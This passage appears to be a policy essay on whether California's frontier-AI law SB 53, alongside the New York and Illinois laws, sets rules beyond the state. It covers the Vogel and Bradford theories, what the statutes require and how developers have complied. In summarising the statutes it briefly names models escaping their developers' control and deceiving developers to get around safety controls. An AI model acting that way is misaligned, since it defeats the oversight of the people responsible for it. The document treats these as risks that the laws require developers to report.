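# The California effect: should one state set de facto global rules for frontier AI?

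## What the California effect is, and what the state laws require

The California effect is the spread of a large, strict jurisdiction's standards to other places through trade. A company that wants to sell in California must meet California's rules, and it may find it cheaper to make one version of its product than two. The name comes from the state's limits on car exhaust. People on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation now apply the term to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because California has passed a law on the companies that train them.

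A developer typically offers much the same model to customers in many countries. If a California law changes how the company tests and guards that model before release, the change also affects customers abroad. The law may then help decide how companies develop models for the whole world, although most of the people who use them cannot vote in California. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes together as a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will offer their models both in those states and in the rest of the country. That claim covers only the United States. The larger claim, that one state sets rules for the world, depends on how rules cross national borders.

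### Vogel's California effect and the case of cars

The political scientist David Vogel named the effect in *Trading up* (1995). Many people feared at the time that open trade would cause a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to keep business from leaving. Vogel argued that trade can also push standards up, when the strict jurisdiction is a market that exporters are unwilling to lose. Ma and Woods (2022), in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, reported that Vogel regards car emissions as the prime example, alongside California's rules on appliance efficiency, hazardous-material labels and building codes.

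In the 1960s California limited car exhaust to fight the smog over Los Angeles, before any federal limits were in force. Manufacturers could leave the largest state market in the country, build a special version for it, or build every car to the California limit. For some years they built separate "California cars". Where a second version cost more than putting cleaner equipment on every car, they built a single design, and a buyer in Ohio got a car that met California's rule although no Ohio law required it. A manufacturer that had already paid for the cleaner design also had less reason to fight the same rule elsewhere, and some reason to want it, because it would burden competitors that hadn't. In the 1980s German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, accepted stricter limits in Europe more readily than their French and Italian rivals.

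Economics only partly explains why California's vehicle emission standards spread. Since 1967 federal law has barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, with an exception for California. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must waive the bar for California unless it finds one of a few grounds for refusal, for instance that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, provided that they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have done so for at least some vehicles. Manufacturers therefore met California's standards across a much larger share of the market than California itself, partly because other states' legislatures and governors had adopted them.

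Congress can also withdraw such a permission. In the spring of 2025 both houses passed three resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority. President Trump signed them on June 12, cancelling the waivers for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035 and for two sets of rules on heavy trucks. California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is not a "rule" under that statute, a view that the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both taken before the vote. The resolutions did not repeal the waiver provision, so the lawsuit is about whether Congress used a lawful procedure to cancel these three waivers. Congress has granted no comparable permission for California's AI law.

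It is unclear how general the effect is, even within environmental policy. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used state-level data from 1977 to 1994 to test whether California also led other states in overall spending on pollution abatement. They found "at best a minor role for California". Most of this spending goes into industrial plants, which do not cross state lines as cars do, so the result does not undermine the evidence from cars, but it is evidence against assuming that every strict California rule spreads beyond California.

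### Bradford's Brussels effect and its five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the global level in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article she expanded into a book of the same name in 2020. The Brussels effect is the European Union's power to set standards worldwide through its market, without treaties or other states' consent. Foreign companies would often prefer a different rule, but they comply because losing European customers would cost them more than complying.

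Earlier work on the California effect had offered examples without stating exactly when to expect it. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the 2012 article, set out five conditions:

- Market size: exporters must lose more by leaving than by adapting. EU rules on the recycling of scrapped cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, and hardly touched American ones, which sold almost none there.
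- Regulatory capacity: the jurisdiction needs expertise and the power to punish. The EU imposed record fines on Intel and Microsoft.
- Strict standards: the strictest rule prevails because a company that meets it also meets the laxer ones. The United States led in consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, then lost that position as Europe's became stricter.
- Targets that cannot move away: European consumers stay in Europe, whereas a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centers.
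- Non-divisibility: the company cannot cheaply keep one product or practice for the strict jurisdiction and another for everywhere else. Dow Chemical made its entire production conform to the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods.

With the first four conditions in place, a jurisdiction can make foreign companies follow its rules in its own market. The rules spread to other markets only if non-divisibility also holds. Dow's obstacle was cost, but Bradford also describes legal and technical obstacles to splitting a product. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval of the deal became irrelevant, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google changed its data practices globally because it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. DVDs are easy to divide, since region codes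 let distributors sell different versions in different places at little cost. Wages are also divisible, because an employer can pay a European minimum wage in Europe and a lower one elsewhere. A product that is hard to divide may not stay that way, because a company that finds a uniform standard expensive has a reason to invent ways of dividing its product. Much of the argument over frontier AI is about how easily a model can be divided between markets.

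Although cars gave the California effect its name, manufacturers can make different versions for different markets, as with DVDs, when they have enough reason to. Bradford cites car manufacturers as companies that use different technologies to meet different national and regional emission standards. The provision allowing other states to copy California's standard is therefore more important to the history than the usual account suggests.

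Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to follow one jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other legislatures copy the rule into their own law. On her account the de facto effect usually comes first, as exporters adjust to the rule and then lobby their home governments to impose the same burden on domestic competitors. Often the de jure effect never follows. American law on competition, privacy and food safety, for example, stayed different from Europe's while large American companies did much of their global business under European rules.

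The two effects need different evidence. A de jure effect can be seen in statutes, and the three state laws on frontier AI closely resemble each other and share whole paragraphs of identical definitions. But the resemblance came about through politics. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed his state's law. New York's governor then negotiated amendments with lawmakers and signed them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced the original text with one that tracks California's. New York copied California's law, but that alone does not show that companies had first adapted to it and then asked New York to follow.

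### What the three laws require

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, under *California SB 53* (2025). New York's counterpart is the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

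All three laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Companies that only use someone else's frontier model fall outside these definitions.

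Most of the duties fall on the large developers. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that internal use,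 every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. These include theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

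The laws differ in several respects:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
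| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No section on it | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

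All three laws give a developer 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority after it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

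SB 53 has strict disclosure requirements but sets almost no standard for how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Each company decides which risks are tolerable and which safeguards suffice. The state can penalize a company for failing to publish its safety framework, making misleading statements about it, or not following it. An exhaust limit, by contrast, sets a number that every manufacturer must meet. The main requirement that could spread from California is therefore that companies explain their approach to safety and keep their published commitments.

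Lawyers disagree on how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonized, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork and point to the Illinois audit requirement, the first of its kind in any state. The laws use harmonized definitions but impose different duties, and California's law, the first of the three, is no longer the strictest. Bradford anticipated that when different jurisdictions are strictest on different points, a company that cannot separate its markets may have to follow a combination of rules stricter than any single regulator required. A large developer subject to all three laws would report incidents within 72 hours to comply with New York and Illinois law and, from 2028, hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

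### Which developers each law covers

No clause in SB 53 limits it to models developed, deployed or operated in California. Its definitions are based on computing power and revenue. To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, and the definition doesn't say where that party must be. Developers must report any critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models, which on the plain wording includes an incident in Singapore. They can meet the whistleblower section's notice requirement by posting a notice in "any workplace" they maintain. Read literally, SB 53 covers every private company in the world that has trained a model above the computing threshold. Whether California could enforce it against a company with no ties to the state is a separate constitutional question.

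Section 1425 of New York's RAISE Act limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such provision, and suggests that it could help New York against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the restriction on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The requirement is easy to meet, though, because a developer that offers its model to customers in New York has deployed it there in part. The act then applies to the model, and the developer's duties are not confined to what happens in the state.

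Illinois falls between the two. Its act uses the words "in whole or in part in this State" only in the requirement that a large developer file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The sections on frameworks, audits, incident reports and whistleblowers contain no such wording.

These differences matter mainly for models that stay inside the company, since the developer of a public chatbot available across the United States falls under all three laws. Suppose a large developer in Texas trains a model above the threshold and only its Texas staff use it. As worded, SB 53 already applies, and the company must send California summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The RAISE Act does not apply to the model until someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. Illinois would not require a disclosure statement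 for the model, but the other sections of its law, as worded, would still cover it.

The missing clause also makes SB 53 different from the car standards. California's exhaust limits apply to vehicles for sale in California, so a manufacturer that builds all its cars to meet them does so by choice. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework that covers its frontier models, with no exception for those it trains or sells elsewhere. A company that publishes one framework for all its models may therefore only be complying with the law, so the framework is weak evidence of a de facto effect. Clearer evidence would be a company extending a practice to models or conduct that the law doesn't cover.

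## How far the state laws reach developers outside the state

A California law can change what an AI developer does worldwide because the developer wants customers in California or because it is located there. Bradford's theory is about access to a market, as when a company in Germany or South Korea follows another jurisdiction's rule so that it can keep selling in that jurisdiction. Location works more directly, because the state can impose duties on a company whose managers, researchers and safety staff work in San Francisco, as it does on any other employer. A change in how that company trains a model then affects everyone who uses the model.

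California's power over companies located there depends on none of Bradford's five conditions, except that the companies must stay. A duty covering all of a company's models would still apply even if the California market were tiny, the rule were laxer than rules elsewhere, and separate versions were cheap to make. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* puts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These companies' behavior is therefore weak evidence of whether California's market can influence a developer in Paris or Hangzhou.

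Companies may leave California if its laws become too expensive, and Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), thought OpenAI would probably leave San Francisco if moving cost less than complying. Training can move even more easily than offices. Google then listed no data centers in California, but had two just across the border in Nevada and another in Oregon. Josephson concluded that companies could easily evade any rule tied to where they build a model. SB 53 doesn't depend on where a model is built, so its wording would still cover a company that moved to Nevada. To escape the law, the company would have to argue that California no longer had the constitutional authority to regulate it.

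### When a company complies everywhere

An out-of-state company facing a new state rule can comply everywhere, keep a separate version of its product for the state, or leave the state's market. It will choose whichever costs least, so the rule spreads only when complying everywhere is the cheapest option.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. In both columns, the company pays 40 if it complies everywhere, pays 10 if it complies only in the state, or loses 200 in profit if it leaves. The columns differ only in the cost of maintaining a second version.

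| | Second version costs 100 | Second version costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 40 | 40 |
| Comply only in the state | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Leave the state | 200 | 200 |
| Cheapest option | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the state |

With these numbers, the California effect holds as long as the second version costs more than 30. If it costs 100, customers in every other state and country also get a product that meets the rule. If it costs 5, only customers in the state do, even though the market is just as large and the rule just as strict. Market size matters because a company with few customers in the state might lose only 20 by leaving, and it would then leave rather than pay 40.

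The cost of complying everywhere also depends on what the company already does. If it has changed its practices to satisfy another government, that cost might be 3 instead of 40. The company would then comply everywhere, and an observer might credit California, even though the state's law would have caused only the last small part of the change.

As worded, SB 53 covers all of a developer's frontier models, so a company abroad that complies only in California is betting that the state can't enforce the law elsewhere.

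### Which duties a company can confine to California

Non-divisibility is a property of each duty, and SB 53 contains duties of very different kinds.

The safety framework is the hardest requirement to confine to one state. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes it as "enterprise-wide", and much of it covers work a company does before the model has any customers. A model has one set of weights, produced by one training process. Securing those weights against theft protects them for users everywhere, and developing a version under different rules could require a second training run. The framework is also a public document that people in any country can read.

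Companies do, however, separate the document they write to comply with the law from their own policy. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The governance framework uses California's threshold for harm, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", which has to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a survey of nine developers by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. California's definitions thus appear in documents that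 apply to models sold worldwide, but they have not replaced the companies' own definitions.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. SB 53 requires no such pledge, so a company can withdraw one and still comply.

A developer can easily limit incident reports to the governments that require them. It sends a report to California's Office of Emergency Services and need not send it to anyone else. OpenAI says its staff check whether an incident is reportable under the applicable laws, then give the relevant authorities what each law requires. A government with no reporting law of its own gains nothing directly from the filing. The monitoring that detects incidents is much harder to limit to one state, because a company has little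 reason to watch for stolen weights or deceptive models for only that state.

Whether developers apply a release condition outside California depends partly on how burdensome it is. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Writing the report costs little compared with training the model, so companies have little reason to treat California separately. A harsher condition, such as a three-month outside test, would give them a reason to. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withhold it from one place. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority, and kept it running elsewhere. xAI's safety framework (2026) provides for offering some functions only to certain groups of users, which requires the same kind of control over access.

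Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so they can exclude Californians in the license but can't stop them from obtaining a copy. If the state set a strict condition on release, these developers would have to meet it worldwide, withhold the weights from everyone, or ignore the law.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Josephson's paper contains an early attempt to predict which California rules on AI would spread. It considered three kinds of rule, all of them hypothetical at the time, and gave a rough probability that each would produce a de facto effect:

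- Rules on training data, about 80%. The example was a law requiring safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. Developers train on text from the whole internet and cannot reliably tell which of it Californians wrote, so they could not avoid the rule by moving or by filtering. Collecting data also comes early in development, which makes a second version expensive. California already had a privacy agency, which voters had created in 2020.
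- Rules based on computing power, about 20%. The example was a law requiring safety features in any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Josephson saw little public demand for such a law, and thought companies could evade it with a weaker model. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a company could offer Californians a copy from before the model crossed the threshold.
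- Rules based on risk, like those in the EU's proposed AI Act, about 80%. They would probably spread for the same reasons as the European ones, and each set of rules would strengthen the other.

Neither reason for the low estimate applies to SB 53, even though its computing threshold makes it resemble the second kind. The bill had political support, and the state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer also couldn't escape the law by offering a weaker copy of its model in California. Josephson had imagined a threshold that decided which models needed safety features, whereas SB 53 uses its threshold to decide which companies have duties. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, whatever it sells in California.

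The estimate for SB 53 need not be 80%, because Josephson was forecasting the spread of requirements for safety features, and SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans. As the paper did foresee, computing thresholds are also still weakened by better methods that let developers train capable models with less computation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the thresholds.

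The forecast for risk-based rules relied on Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which examined the proposed AI Act part by part. Josephson reports that its central idea is the fork, the point in development at which a company has to start making two versions. If the fork comes early, the company will prefer one compliant product for the whole world, because making two would mean doing most of the expensive work twice, but if it comes late, the company can make a small adjustment for one market only.

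Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the EU's rules to spread for some general-purpose models, for AI that companies use to hire and manage workers, and for AI inside products such as medical devices. They did not expect this for systems that are already local, such as traffic control or university admissions, or for rules that only require telling users something. A company can add a line saying that a chatbot is not human to its European website only. They used California's 2018 bot disclosure law as a case study. Josephson cautioned that although many bots outside California also identify themselves, ordinary good practice in customer service could explain this without any California effect.

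By this reasoning, the parts of SB 53 that affect how a company develops its models should spread beyond California, but the filings to state offices should not. This spread is less certain than it would be for an EU law, because California has about 39 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a foreign developer loses much less by leaving California. Similar laws in New York and Illinois bring the number of people covered to roughly 70 million.

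### What developers have done

Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, have complied openly. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its framework, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) followed with its governance framework on May 28. Their location is enough to explain their compliance. Anthropic also described the law as formalizing practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow", and had published its own scaling policy in 2023. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it is not a clear example of California's influence on European developers because its parent company, Alphabet, is in California.

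Evidence from developers based in other US states is weaker. xAI trained its models in Memphis, Tennessee, and xAI (2025) stated at the end of December that its framework complied with SB 53. But the company also had its main offices in Palo Alto, so its case doesn't clearly show that the law reaches developers outside California. Microsoft and Amazon, both based in Washington State, would be better tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes both among the companies with published safety policies. It is unclear whether either has published a framework under SB 53 or trained a model that would require one.

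Mistral, based in Paris, had no public safety framework on June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, although it had signed the commitments that companies made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Three Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had none either, although they had signed Chinese industry commitments. This doesn't show that the four companies were defying California, because some or all may fall below the computing threshold, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework.

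In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's chief of global affairs called Chinese companies "unlikely to abide by US state laws" (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI competes with those companies and was arguing for lighter rules, but the cost comparison gives its prediction some support. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little in California, and a state would struggle to collect a penalty if it had no access to the developer's staff or assets.

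All five companies with frameworks in the institute's survey were based in California or had a parent company based there, and the four without were in France and China. This pattern would be expected if location mainly determines which companies publish frameworks, though differences in size and computing power could also produce it. A framework citing SB 53 from a foreign developer clearly above both thresholds would be much better evidence that access to the California market leads developers to comply, but the survey contains no such case. It is also unclear whether any developer has limited what it offers in California because of the law.

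Foreign companies may publish safety frameworks for reasons other than California's laws. METR's comparison of frameworks includes Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks published following the Seoul summit. The median score was about 18%, partly because the commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A law that requires companies to publish and follow their frameworks can make the commitments more binding without making them much stricter.

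### Copying by other states, and the European alternative

The de jure effect is easier to document, at least within the United States. When Newsom signed SB 53, he said it would "provide a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies" beyond California, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York then rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's text, and Illinois used the same definitions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both states' legislation in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the California law.

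CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state and international measures up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the strictest state bills had stalled, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. It also found four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation. This overlap shows that governments are converging, but not that any of them copied California.

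The copying also does not fit Bradford's usual sequence, in which companies first adapt to a strict rule and then ask other governments to impose it on their competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wants a federal law with similar contents, but it proposed the federal law in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and was asking governments to require what it already did.

The companies may instead have been following Europe. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers much of what California later required, including a framework with defined risk thresholds.

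OpenAI used this overlap to argue against separate state rules. In the letter of August 11, 2025, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. He argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies, and that a state could not match national bodies in tests that require sensitive information and security expertise. California did not adopt the proposal. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports.

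OpenAI got part of what it had asked for by writing one document for both jurisdictions. Its governance framework is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one it prepares under the EU code. Its contents reflect both sets of rules. The thresholds for harm match those in California's statute. The section on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, has no counterpart in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI covers the same risk in its June 2026 framework and attributes the term to the EU code.

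The EU code does not fully explain what developers publish. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, yet published a fuller safety framework in April 2026. Unlike the EU code, California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the framework itself. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its framework under the code. If California, New York and Illinois repealed their laws, a developer that had signed the EU code would still have to assess and reduce severe risks, but it could go back to publishing only a summary of how it does so.

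## The objection that other people have no vote in California

Only Californians elect the legislators who wrote SB 53, and some critics object to the law's influence elsewhere for that reason, however sensible its contents are. Their argument has four premises:

1. People should have a say in the rules that govern them.
2. California's rules on frontier AI govern people elsewhere in practice.
3. Those people cannot vote in California.
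4. Nobody who represents them has agreed to the rules.

The critics conclude that California should leave these rules to Congress, because it answers to more of the people affected.

People who make this objection rarely set it out in steps. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that the administration did not "want California to set the rules for AI across the country", The Hill reported. The same month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). In the R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, Thierer and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned that "the preferences of one state legislature" would decide the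 nation's AI future.

These critics also think the rules are costly and badly designed, which is a separate complaint. Someone who objected only to California making the rules would accept the same rules from Congress. Thierer might accept some of them, since he suggested that Congress consider its own transparency requirements while barring the states from regulating frontier models.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, rejects a common defense of state laws as experiments, in which one state tries a policy and the others watch and then copy or avoid it. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Chilson replied that an experiment has to stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." If every state gets the product that California's rule has changed, no unaffected state is left to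 compare with California, and people who never agreed to the trial bear some of the burden. A state that prefers lighter regulation can't try it either. Thierer takes this point from the legal scholar Dan Burk, who made it about the internet in 1997.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also call California's policy an experiment, but they expect its value to come from the evidence it produces. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and other governments can use that information when they write their own rules. A legislator in Ohio can read Anthropic's framework even if Ohio has no such law. These disclosures partly answer Chilson's worry about learning, although nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved in 2026 without SB 53. They don't answer the worry about who pays.

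### Who should have a say

Almost everyone accepts that people should have a say in the rules that govern them, but political theorists disagree about who that includes. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey a law or face punishment by the state should have a say in making it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, even if the decision doesn't require them to do anything.

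The all-affected principle fits the critics' complaint better, but it is very demanding. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, and the decision depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, the electorate would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most public questions is close to everyone alive. California grows about four-fifths of the world's almonds, so its groundwater rules affect what bakers in Germany pay, yet few people think Germans should vote on those rules. Goodin kept the principle despite such results. Where a worldwide vote is impractical, one alternative is to limit what any single electorate may decide, and the critics of SB 53 want such a limit.

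An out-of-state developer has a claim under either principle, because SB 53 imposes duties on it and lets the state penalize it for not meeting them. People routinely obey laws they had no vote on, as a Nevada driver does on a California road, and the usual justification is that they chose to enter. A company that sells its model in California has made that choice, but SB 53 as worded also covers companies that haven't, such as a Texas company whose model is used only by its own staff in Texas. California could remove most of that complaint by copying the clause that limits New York's RAISE Act to models with some connection to the state.

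SB 53 does not impose rules on a user in Ohio, but it may change the product they use, for example by affecting how thoroughly the developer tests it or when it comes out. Under the all-subjected principle, that effect does not entitle the Ohioan to a vote, just as buying a car does not entitle them to a vote on workplace rules at the Michigan factory that built it. Critics who speak for the rest of the country therefore need a version of the all-affected principle that does not also give Germans a vote on groundwater.

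Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have influence in proportion to what they have at stake. By that standard, the almond buyer should have hardly any say. How much say the Ohioan should have depends on what California does to the product. A duty to publish a document changes little for them, but an order to withdraw the model could change a great deal.

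Like the Ohioan, a user in Kenya has no vote in California, but the Kenyan has no senator in Washington either. Thierer and Frazier want a federal law that displaces the states' laws on frontier models. Congress would then set rules for the same models, so the Ohioan would have a say and the Kenyan still would not. If it is wrong for a law to affect people who have no vote, a federal law is wrong too, and so is the EU's AI Act. A critic can reply that only citizens of the same country owe one another a vote, and that frontier AI is a national matter. That is a coherent view of American federalism, but a critic who holds it can no longer claim that everyone a rule governs in practice should have a say in it.

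### Whether Congress has agreed on their behalf

Ohio elects two senators and 15 representatives to Congress, which can pass a law to pre-empt, or override, state laws on AI. Defenders of the state laws can therefore say that Ohioans' representatives have had the chance to object and have let the laws stand.

Congress has considered the matter several times. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or systems for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Hung (2026) recounts the vote in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* and reads it as a clear rejection of the moratorium and a decision to keep a role for the states. It was not a vote for SB 53, which California had not yet passed. The moratorium covered every kind of AI law and put no federal rules in their place, so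 a senator could oppose it to protect a state law on deepfakes without wanting California to regulate frontier developers.

That November, supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. In a letter to Congress, 36 attorneys general from states and territories opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The attorneys general of Ohio, Utah, Tennessee and Indiana all signed. So some officials elected outside California did take its side on pre-emption. But they were defending their own power to pass and enforce laws, and were mainly concerned about AI-assisted scams and chatbots that harm children. Ohio's attorney general could sign without agreeing that California should regulate AI for Ohio.

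In June 2026, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more targeted draft bill. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange, requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

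In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. By December, Trahan had revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

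Within eighteen months, the main proposals in Congress went from blocking state laws to setting a federal minimum that states could exceed. None of them is law, and Congress's failure to act does not amount to consent. A bill has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature or survive a veto, and most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate, so state laws can survive even if a majority in each chamber wants to displace them. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that congressional inaction is itself the problem because, without a federal law, large Democratic states "will impose their will on the rest of the nation".

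The rejoinder is right that Congress's inaction doesn't prove consent, but it doesn't prove opposition either. The dispute is about what should happen while Congress is deadlocked. In the American system states may generally legislate until Congress displaces them, so deadlock favors California. Thierer would reverse that for frontier models, but Congress would have to pass a bill to do it. Congress did consent to California setting its own car emissions standards when it wrote the state's waiver into the Clean Air Act. It could consent in the same way on AI by passing a law that expressly preserved stricter state laws.

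### Clauses that accept federal standards

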